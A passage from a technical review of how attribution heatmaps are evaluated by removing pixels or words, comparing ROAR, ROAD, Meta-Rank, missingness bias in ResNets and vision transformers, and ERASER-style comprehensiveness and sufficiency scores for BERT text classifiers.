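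Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep the accuracy high. They expect to detect this by measuring accuracy after removing several different shares of the features, since accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is gone. Such a drop shows that the data contained copies, but it does not reveal which copy the original network used. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, as shown by the 63.53% accuracy from a tenth of the pixels.

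"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tests ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. It trains a linear model and removes the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until only the four informative features were left. The paper concludes that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

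Their formula for the data suggests a different conclusion:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero only for the four informative features. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 features and is typically about ten times stronger than the signal. A good linear model has to cancel it, and the least-squares solution uses the uninformative features to do so. In a two-feature version, one feature is $z/10 + \eta$ and the other is $\eta$. The model subtracts the second from the first, so it depends heavily on a feature that contains no information about the label.

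The fall without retraining therefore correctly measured, at least in part, what the original model depended on. A retrained model can cancel $\eta$ using only the four informative features. ROAR scored the ranking by which features contain the label information rather than by which features the original model used.

### When the mask gives away the class

A new network can also learn from the holes themselves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removal leaves a blank patch on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The new network can predict the class from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

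One experiment tested how much real masks reveal by training a network on CIFAR-10 with no image content, only black-and-white maps of the pixels a heatmap would remove. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues analyse this leak with *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image after filling:

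$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

- $I(x';C)$ is all the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the new network's accuracy.
- $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is what the remaining pixel values add for someone who already knows the mask. The test is meant to measure this.
- $I(C;M)$ is the class information in the shape of the mask.
- $I(C;M \mid x')$ is the class information that the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image.

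The equation follows from calculating the total information that the image and the mask give about the class in two orders, image first and mask first, and setting the two totals equal. In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. The mask reveals all of it, and the remaining pixels add nothing. A black filling makes the mask visible, so there is nothing to subtract, and the altered image contains $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the filling hid the mask completely, the result would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and the new network could only guess.

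Accuracy follows this information only roughly. With two equally common classes, half a bit allows a best possible accuracy anywhere between 75% and 89%.

### ROAD's filling and the agreement it produces

Rong and colleagues hide the mask with *noisy linear* filling, which estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their exact averages. A network trained to find replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour, but many more with noisy linear filling.

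They ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs. least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs. least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs. without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

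With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The change in filling also changed which method ranked first. With retraining and the most relevant pixels removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last of four versions when the filling was a fixed colour. With noisy linear filling, it came first, and the squared and variance versions, which had done so well in the ROAR study, came third and last. The SmoothGrad version's rise fits the leak, because its masks alone had been enough for almost 80% accuracy.

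The agreement between the two removal orders did not carry over to Food-101, which has larger photographs. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in either order. But without retraining, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with a fixed colour and −0.03 with the noisy linear filling. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and point out that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. However, they recommend using the noisy linear filling without retraining, and the two orders showed no agreement in that set-up.

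Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, so filling in removed pixels with the average of their neighbours largely restores scattered pixels but not the middle of a large gap. The test may therefore still favour heatmaps that remove compact areas.

### Negative evidence left in the picture

ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with negative values stay in the image longest. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that these pixels are a key reason why ROAR ranks established methods below random. They call this the *Sign issue*.

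Suppose handwritten ones and sevens share a vertical stroke. Heatmaps for ones give the stroke positive values, while those for sevens may give it negative values because it also suggests a one. Removal then deletes the stroke from the ones and leaves it in the sevens. Because the stroke now occurs only in sevens, a new network trained on the altered data can use it to recognise them. Cai and colleagues argue that shared features become more informative in this way under mild conditions, though their proof relies on an approximation.

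Negative values on the object itself are not necessarily a mistake. Classifiers usually convert raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if another's falls. If the only two classes, "seven" and "one", start with equal scores and a stroke raises the score for "seven" by 1 and for "one" by 2, the probability of "seven" falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

The results from Hooker and colleagues support part of this explanation. When they squared the heatmap values, which removes the sign, the basic methods went from performing worse than random to slightly better. But the gain was far too small to explain the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

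As a correction, Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining on those. They think Hooker and colleagues dismissed this test too early, because the ROAR results they compared it with mixed signed and unsigned heatmaps. In the extended version of the paper, Cai and colleagues (2025) report these accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
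|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, keep and retrain (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

Under ROAR, every method does worse than random. Under keep and retrain, integrated gradients comes first on all three datasets, although its lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

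The MNIST figures are a reason for caution. A new network trained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels reaches 99% accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom tenth reaches 97%, so either end of the ranking is enough to recognise the digits. This may be because the pixel values are redundant or because the masks reveal the class. Keep and retrain does not stop masks from revealing the class, and a heatmap scores better when they do. Rong and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a heatmap would get a perfect score without explaining anything, because it blanks out the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other.

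Cai and colleagues don't use ROAD's filling because they want removed pixels to have integrated gradients' reference value. This match gives integrated gradients an advantage that the gradient and SmoothGrad cannot have.

They also propose a test that retrains only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds. It is about a hundred times faster than full retraining and stays closer to the original network. In the example with duplicate features, the test works if the frozen layers pass on only feature 1. If they pass on both features and the original last layer ignores feature 2, a new last layer can still learn to use it. The frozen layers also have to process images unlike those they were trained on, as they do without retraining. With random removal on MNIST, accuracy was 32.9% after retraining only the last layer, compared with 78.6%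 after full retraining.

The ImageNet comparison combined this test with one that removes the pixels with the largest absolute values first, and scored each method by the area between the two accuracy curves. On a ResNet50, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad 9.6. On Swin-T, a transformer, integrated gradients scored 3.3 and SmoothGrad 14.4. A combination of the two methods scored about 30 on both networks.

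Cai and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients fails on Swin-T and suggest two possible causes, which they did not test separately. But when integrated gradients ranked first on the small datasets, they counted this as evidence for their test, because theory led them to expect it. The expected ranking cannot validate the test if a low rank would count only against integrated gradients.

### What the new network's accuracy describes

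Song and colleagues give an example in which a heatmap improves its ROAR score by ignoring the model. Each input is two coin flips, and the label equals the first. The original model may rely on either flip, and a truthful heatmap ranks that flip highest. A fixed heatmap always ranks the first flip highest. Removing the first flip leaves no information about the label, so the fixed heatmap always gets the best possible score, while the truthful heatmap gets a worse one whenever the model relies on the second flip. The case is artificial because training normally discourages reliance on a useless feature, but it shows that ROAR rewards heatmaps for finding the label information in the data.

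They also blurred real heatmaps before running the tests. Blurring does not use the model, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing brought its own method's ROAR results level with those of the leading methods.

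The blurring results don't prove that the tests reward the wrong thing, because a blur can legitimately improve a ranking by averaging out noise, even though it adds no information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contained no information about the model.

A retraining curve shows how well networks of one design can learn the labels from the remaining parts of the images and the shape of the gaps. If accuracy holds steady, enough label information remains, whether or not the original network used it. If accuracy falls, the removed parts contained information that the new network could not recover from the rest, but the original network may have relied on something else.

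The curve supports two narrower conclusions about the original network. First, the gap between its accuracy on the altered images and that of a retrained network, such as 0.5% versus 63.53%, shows how much of its failure cannot be explained by lost information. Second, if new networks cannot beat chance using only a certain set of pixels, the original network probably did not get its accuracy from those pixels alone. It may still have needed them in combination with others, just as the linear model needed features that carried no label information to cancel the disturbance.

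## How the evaluated image model changes the result

Retraining replaces the network being explained with a new one. Researchers who keep the original network have to assume that its response to a damaged picture shows what it used in the intact one. In the 2015 comparison, sensitivity analysis fell below chance on SUN397 but not on MIT Places with the same network, which gave an early reason to doubt that assumption. Later experiments measured how much the response depends on the shape of the damage, the network's architecture and its training pictures.

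### Scattered pixels beat a heatmap

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, either in Grad-CAM's order or at random, and recorded the class score of VGG-16, a convolutional network. A random order uses no information about the network, so the score ought to fall most slowly with random removal. At first, however, it fell faster with random removal than with Grad-CAM's order. The difference shrank as they removed more pixels.

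The comparison covered six explanation methods and replaced the removed pixels with either zeros or random noise. The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation always made the score fall faster than the other three methods, which included Grad-CAM. The pixels that these three faster methods ranked highest are scattered over the picture, much like a random selection, whereas those of the other three form connected areas. The faster methods may have found more important pixels, or scattered holes may lower the score wherever they are.

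To separate the two, Wang and Wang removed $n$ pixels at random from Grad-CAM's top $N$, where $N$ was between 15,000 and 30,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels. This produces speckled damage within the area Grad-CAM marks. The result is Grad-CAM's own mask when $n = N$ and a random mask when $N$ covers the whole image.

Each of Grad-CAM's top $n$ pixels has an $n/N$ chance of being removed, so the speckled mask and Grad-CAM's own mask of the same size share that fraction of their pixels on average. The overlap is 75% when 9,000 pixels are drawn from the top 12,000, and 18% when they are drawn from the whole picture.

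All the speckled masks lowered the score faster than both Grad-CAM's order and a fully random order. The difference from Grad-CAM was largest near $n = N/2$, where half of the removed pixels come from outside Grad-CAM's top $n$. If Grad-CAM's ranking were right and only lost information mattered, replacing top-ranked pixels with lower-ranked ones should have slowed the decline. The speckled masks also lowered the score more than speckle spread over the whole picture, so the location of the pixels also matters. Wang and Wang conclude that isolation and information both contribute a great deal to the decline.

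They acknowledge that they could not independently vary the masked area, the number of masked pixels and how isolated those pixels were. A speckled mask spreads over more of the object than a compact one with the same number of pixels, so it may damage more of the evidence.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the networks that Song and colleagues retrained did far better after scattered removal than after removal of a rectangle of the same size. Scattered holes apparently remove less information than compact ones but can still do more harm to a network that was not trained on them.

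Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing 15% of the pixels, to keep the images close to the training data. Stopping early is reasonable for other kinds of damage, but it does little to reduce the effect of scattered pixels, which is strongest in the early steps. A heatmap can therefore still score better because it is speckled.

### Rankings on different networks and datasets

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built the Meta-Rank benchmark to measure how far a ranking of explanation methods carries over from one setting to another. They tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images). They used 13 of the 24 possible pairings of network and dataset, each with two removal orders, for a total of 26 tests.

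The results cover every pairing of three of the networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) with three of the datasets, so either the network or the dataset can be changed while the other stays fixed. The resulting rankings of explanation methods were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, with values above 0.8 classed as strong, 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate and anything lower as weak.

| What differs between the two tests | Number of comparisons | Strong correlations |
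|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Only two correlations between networks were strong, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one in each removal order. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, LRP ranked last for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but ranked third from last for the same architecture on Food-101.

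The cut-off of 0.8 is fairly strict for eight methods, for which the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{84},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that method $i$ moves. If the first method drops to fifth place and the next four move up by one, the squares add up to 20 and $\rho$ is 0.76. One misplaced method is therefore enough to miss the cut-off. The table shows that the networks seldom agree closely, but not that their rankings have little in common.

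The study also can't show why the rankings differ. An explanation method may describe one network better than another, or the networks may react differently to the same damage, and either would change the order of the methods.

Duan and colleagues found much better agreement between *checkpoints*, copies of one network saved at different stages of training. For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial images, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 rounds were almost the same, and those after 50 rounds differed only slightly more. Measurement noise is therefore less likely to have caused the disagreement between networks. But checkpoints from one training run share much of what they have learned, so the result does not show that two separately trained copies of a ResNet-18 would agree.

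They also tried ROAD, the test that fills in removed pixels using their neighbours. They picked four of the 26 tests at random and found only moderate or weak correlations between the rankings. The four tests came from two pairings, ResNet-18 with aerial images and Inception-v4 with Food-101, so the network and the dataset always changed together. The result shows that ROAD does not guarantee a stable ranking, but it does not show which of the two changes affected the ranking.

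### A single score from 26 tests

Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they compute $P_{pq}$, the share of tests in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$. They then look for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

With 13 wins out of 26, the difference is 0. With 20 wins, it is $\log(20/6)$, or about 1.2. Eight methods form 28 pairs, which gives 28 equations for only eight scores, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately.

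| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of these eight. The gap between the first two methods corresponds to winning about 56% of the tests, or 14 to 15 of the 26.

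LRP placed fifth overall, but it was last on one network and did much better on two others. In the extreme case, method A would win every test on half of the networks and method B would win every test on the other half. The leaderboard would show a tie, although anyone who knew which network they had could pick the better method with certainty.

The scores also depend on which tests the researchers included. Ten of the 26 tests use the aerial images and four use Places-365, because Duan and colleagues ran more networks on the aerial images. Each test counts equally, regardless of how much a method wins by.

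Duan and colleagues expect a varied set of tests to cancel out the errors that masking causes. But averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If speckled masking disrupts all convolutional networks, speckled heatmaps will have an advantage in every test and therefore in the average. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which rank highest in the table, also score best on a linear model when masked pixels are replaced with zeros. That may be a coincidence, but adding more networks would not remove a bias from the removal procedure they all share.

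### A crossword puzzle in place of a flatworm

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph of a flatworm and gave the altered photograph to a ResNet-50. Depending on which patches were black, the network classified it as a cliff dwelling, or as a crossword or jigsaw puzzle, both of which resemble a grid of black squares.

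Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for errors caused by the filling that replaces removed parts of an image, rather than by the loss of those parts. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, randomly blacking out half of each picture shifted the predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the picture removed, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first.

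The bias also appeared in Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes. It also appeared with mean-colour, random-colour and noise fillings. The bias was smaller with a blurred filling or very large patches, but blurring did not remove all the information, since people could still roughly recognise some fully blurred photographs.

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out, so the gaps don't need to be filled. It turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can drop some. When tokens were dropped, a small transformer called ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even after losing large parts of the picture, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original. When Jain and colleagues blacked out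 the patches instead, ViT-S showed more bias than with dropped tokens but less than the ResNet, so part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself.

### What missingness bias does to a comparison of heatmaps

Jain and colleagues then removed top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions survived, using heatmaps from LIME. This method masks random parts of a picture, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the parts present. The weights of that linear model form the heatmap. For each of the two networks, they compared four sets of heatmaps:

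- LIME heatmaps for the network itself;
- LIME heatmaps for a copy with the same architecture and a different random start;
- LIME heatmaps for the other architecture;
- random heatmaps.

On the ResNet, all four kinds of heatmap changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish a heatmap made for this network from a random one. On ViT-S, its own heatmaps changed the most predictions, followed by the second copy's, while the ResNet's heatmaps and the random ones changed few.

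A repeat of the test used networks trained on images with a random half of the patches removed. This time the ResNet's own heatmaps scored better than the other three, and the results for ViT-S hardly changed. The procedure differs from ROAR, where each explanation method determines which pixels are removed before training. Here the removal is random, so the masks contain no clue to the class and one network can be used to evaluate all the heatmaps.

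The improvement on the ResNet could come from better heatmaps, a more reliable test, or both, because LIME also works by masking. Missingness bias can distort both the heatmaps and the test on the ordinary ResNet, and training on masked images can correct both. LIME also has an advantage on ViT-S because it fits the network's response to dropped tokens, which is what the test measures. A method can benefit in much the same way from a reference image that matches the test's filling. The fast decline with random heatmaps on the ResNet is the clearest sign of a fault in the test itself, since LIME cannot have caused it.

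### One missing patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, also train the network on damaged pictures, but they make the damage in training match the damage in the test exactly. Their test is the *in-domain single-deletion score*:

1. Take an already trained network and train it for another 30 rounds. In half of the training images, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros.
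2. For each test image, replace each of the 16 patches in turn, restoring the previous one, and record how far the raw score for the class falls.
3. Add up the heatmap values within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all ImageNet evaluation images.

A heatmap that ranks the patches correctly in every image scores 1, and random heatmaps score 0 on average. Both training and testing use 16 intact pictures for every picture missing a given patch. The choice of patch does not depend on the image or the class, so knowing which patch is missing does not help predict the class.

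Hesse and colleagues scored the same methods on a ResNet-50 with three tests. The first removes patches cumulatively from the original network's input, the second removes one patch at a time from the same network's input, and the third is the new test. Higher is better in all three columns, but the first uses a different scale.

| Method | Cumulative, original network | Single patch, original network | Single patch, after extra training |
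|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, noise reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM leads on the original network, and integrated gradients with a noise reference leads after the extra training. The two single-patch rankings of the 19 methods still have a correlation of 0.89, so the order mostly stays the same. Even the top method scores only 0.255, so its ranking of the patches agrees weakly with their measured effects.

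The new test is much less sensitive to the choice of filling than deletion tests on ordinary networks are. When Hesse and colleagues used random values or a blur for both the extra training and the test, the resulting rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Changing the number of patches from 16 to 4 or 64 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90, although with 64 patches most methods scored close to zero.

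These results support the idea that unfamiliar fillings cause much of the instability in other tests. But removing one patch at a time also changes the picture less than removing most of it, and the experiment on fillings does not separate the two effects.

The test gains stability by ignoring combinations of patches. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from either of two patches alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so the test treats both as unimportant. A cumulative curve would drop once both were removed. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification, arguing that any explanation simplifies the network.

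### Whether the verdict applies to the original network

Extra training can change what a network uses. Suppose two patches always carry the same signal, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and a network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its original weights are $(1, 0)$, so it uses only the first patch. It is then trained to output 1 when either patch may be missing. If the weights still add up to 1, losing patch 1 causes a squared error of $w_1^2$, and losing patch 2 causes $w_2^2$. The sum of these errors is 1 for the original weights and falls to its minimum of 0.5 at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

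Training on images with missing patches rewards the network for spreading its reliance across patches. The original network and the retrained one give the same output for every intact picture, but a heatmap that scores patch 1 far above patch 2 is correct only for the original.

Hesse and colleagues checked how much their extra training had changed the ResNet-50. Its accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, while the probabilities of the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The Grad-CAM maps before and after the training differed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between the two architectures. Individual channels in the last convolutional layer still responded most strongly to much the same images.

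The similar accuracies and probabilities are weak evidence, since they would look the same in the example with two patches. The Grad-CAM comparison is more useful because the maps should show a large shift from one part of the picture to another. However, the comparison relies on one of the explanation methods that the test is supposed to evaluate.

The training changed how the network responds to missing patches. When Hesse and colleagues removed the patch whose loss did the most harm, the original ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of the pictures correctly and the new one 54.0%. This gain could mean either that the network learned to ignore the filling, which would make the test fairer, or that it learned to use other parts of the picture, which would change the correct heatmap.

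For the same reason, the new ranking does not show that Grad-CAM is the worse explanation of the original ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues computed the heatmaps and measured the drops on the retrained network, so both changed. People who can choose their network can avoid the problem by using the retrained one, as Hesse and colleagues suggest. It is about as accurate, and the comparison then applies to the network in use. Someone who has to explain a decision the original network has already made can't do this.

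### Vision transformers

Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S with dropped tokens behaved much the same whether or not it had been trained on incomplete images. They therefore argue that researchers can test the original transformer directly. This is a good reason to prefer dropped tokens, though similar rates of changed predictions do not prove that both versions use the same patches.

Hesse and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, also suggest that transformers are less affected by filled patches. Extra training raised its accuracy without the most harmful patch by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the ResNet-50. But a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, gained only 6.8 points. Networks that aren't transformers can therefore also be less sensitive to a filling.

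Most explanation methods scored lower on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50. Integrated gradients with a noise reference and a version of LRP designed for transformers did best on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues found the order of the methods fairly stable across these two networks and VGG-16, whereas Meta-Rank found disagreement. Meta-Rank leaves out transformers because many explanation methods don't apply to them directly.

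Recent studies of transformers don't all use the same test. *Less is More* (2025) uses deletion and insertion, which it calls "objective faithfulness metrics", to evaluate its heatmaps for CLIP and other models built on vision transformers. Its deletion test replaces regions with a fixed value, whereas Poolpol and colleagues also made the transformer ignore the removed patches in their study of breast MRI scans.

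Cai and colleagues found that the ranking of methods reversed between a ResNet50 and the transformer Swin-T. Their test retrains the last layer, so it does not show how the methods would rank on the original transformer with dropped tokens.

### What to report about the model

Readers need to know which trained network produced the scores, because an architecture's name covers many different networks. Jain and colleagues found that heatmaps from a second ViT-S did worse than the evaluated network's own, although the two networks differed only in their random initialization. A report should therefore identify the weights, the training data and any masking used during training, including the shape of the masked regions and how much of the image they covered. It should also specify whether the heatmaps and the curve come from the same network.

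The result also depends on which model output the curve measures. Suppose the correct class has a raw score of 5 and the only other class has 4. Region A contributes 3 to both scores, and region B contributes 2 to the correct class and nothing to the other. A heatmap for the correct class correctly ranks A first. But removing A lowers the scores to 2 and 1, so the prediction and its probability stay the same, while removing B leaves them at 3 and 4 and changes the prediction. Wang and Wang object to accuracy as a measure for this reason. Meta-Rank uses accuracy, and Hesse and colleagues use the raw score.

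Probabilities also depend on how confident a network is in general. If a network has two classes and removing a region reduces the predicted class's lead in raw score from 4 to 2, its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Halving all the raw scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but the same removal then reduces the probability from 0.88 to 0.73. A larger area over the curve on one network than on another therefore does not necessarily mean that the heatmaps for the first network are better.

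Rank correlations such as the one Hesse and colleagues used avoid this problem, but they still reflect how easy a network is to explain. BagNet-33 scored 0.797 in their test, three times the score of the best method on the ResNet-50. It bases its decision on small local patches, which suits a test that removes one patch at a time.

Removing pixels in random order on the same network shows how much of the decline any removal would cause. *EvalAttAI* (2023) scales its results so that the random order always equals 1, which makes curves from a standard, an adversarially trained and a Bayesian network easier to compare. The experiment by Wang and Wang suggests a second control, in which random removal leaves holes of the same size and spread as removal guided by the heatmap. Without this control, a method can score better because the pixels it removes are scattered, and so look more faithful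 than it is.

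## Deleting words from language models

Researchers who explain text classifiers make the same inference with words in place of pixels. If deleting the top-ranked words of a film review quickly lowers the score for "positive", they consider the heatmap faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual scores come from *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) write $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability for class $j$, the class it predicts for the full text $x$, and $r$ for the words that the heatmap marks:

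$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the marked words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency count as better.

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull but charming film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and the heatmap marks "charming". If "a dull but film" gets 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.70. If "charming" alone gets 0.95, sufficiency is −0.05. Sufficiency is negative because deleting the unmarked words removed "dull", which was evidence against "positive".

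DeYoung and colleagues grade a whole ranking by averaging each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Comprehensiveness then follows the most-relevant-first curve. Sufficiency follows only the later part of the least-relevant-first curve, where half or more of the text is gone. Both scores therefore test the top half of the heatmap's ranking.

They can still disagree. These are results for a network built on BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

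| Heatmap | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, attention weights score better than a random order on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. LIME scores best in every column, but here too it has an advantage because it fits what the test measures. On the film reviews, attention weights agree best with the passages people marked, and LIME agrees much less. DeYoung and colleagues offer these scores as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

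### What to put in place of a word

Reviewers don't write phrases like "a dull but film", so part of the 0.70 may come from the broken grammar. Deletion also shortens the text and moves later words forward, which changes the word positions that transformers use. Sometimes deletion leaves a normal sentence with a different meaning, as when it removes "not" from "not good".

The alternative is a *mask token*, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. In their first phase of training, models such as BERT learn to predict hidden words in text with about 15% of the words masked. Engineers then usually fine-tune the model as a classifier on intact text. A review with half of its words masked is unlike the training text in either phase.

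Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five replacement rules:

- deleting the word;
- inserting the mask token;
- replacing the word's internal representation with zeros;
- blocking the transformer's attention to the word;
- having a language model propose substitutes and averaging the predictions over them.

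They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two datasets, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. All five rules hide the original content completely, unlike a mild blur on an image, so accuracy is a fairly good sign of how well the model handles the missing words.

Blocking attention and inserting the mask token did best. With RoBERTa on film-review sentences, deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention. With BERT on the same sentences, zeros were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. The language model's substitutes were often more than 10 points behind the best rule, but the comparison was uneven because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random selections of words for the other four rules and used only one selection for the substitutes, which are slow to compute. Ten selections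 reveal far more of the text than one does, so the result doesn't show that plausible substitutes are worse.

### Scores that come from the random start

Hooker and colleagues objected to removal tests because a drop can come from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one fixed model, because replacing the words changed its prediction, and that a model that handled masked text well would be a different model.

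Their own objection is that a model's response to masked words may not reflect what it learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to describe. They imagine a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The model's response to it therefore depends largely on its starting weights and training settings.

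Suppose two copies of this model both give "charming" a score of 0.9, but the first gives the mask token 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. The word's measured importance is then 0.1 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it. Each number correctly describes how its model behaves, but the difference between them comes from random initialization.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose *Counterfactual Training*, which adds a copy of each training text with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the four replacement rules they tried almost disappeared.

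They then computed heatmaps and scores for ordinary BERT models and for models with this training. These are the results on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, in percentage points:

| Method | Suff., ordinary | Suff., retrained | Compr., ordinary | Compr., retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
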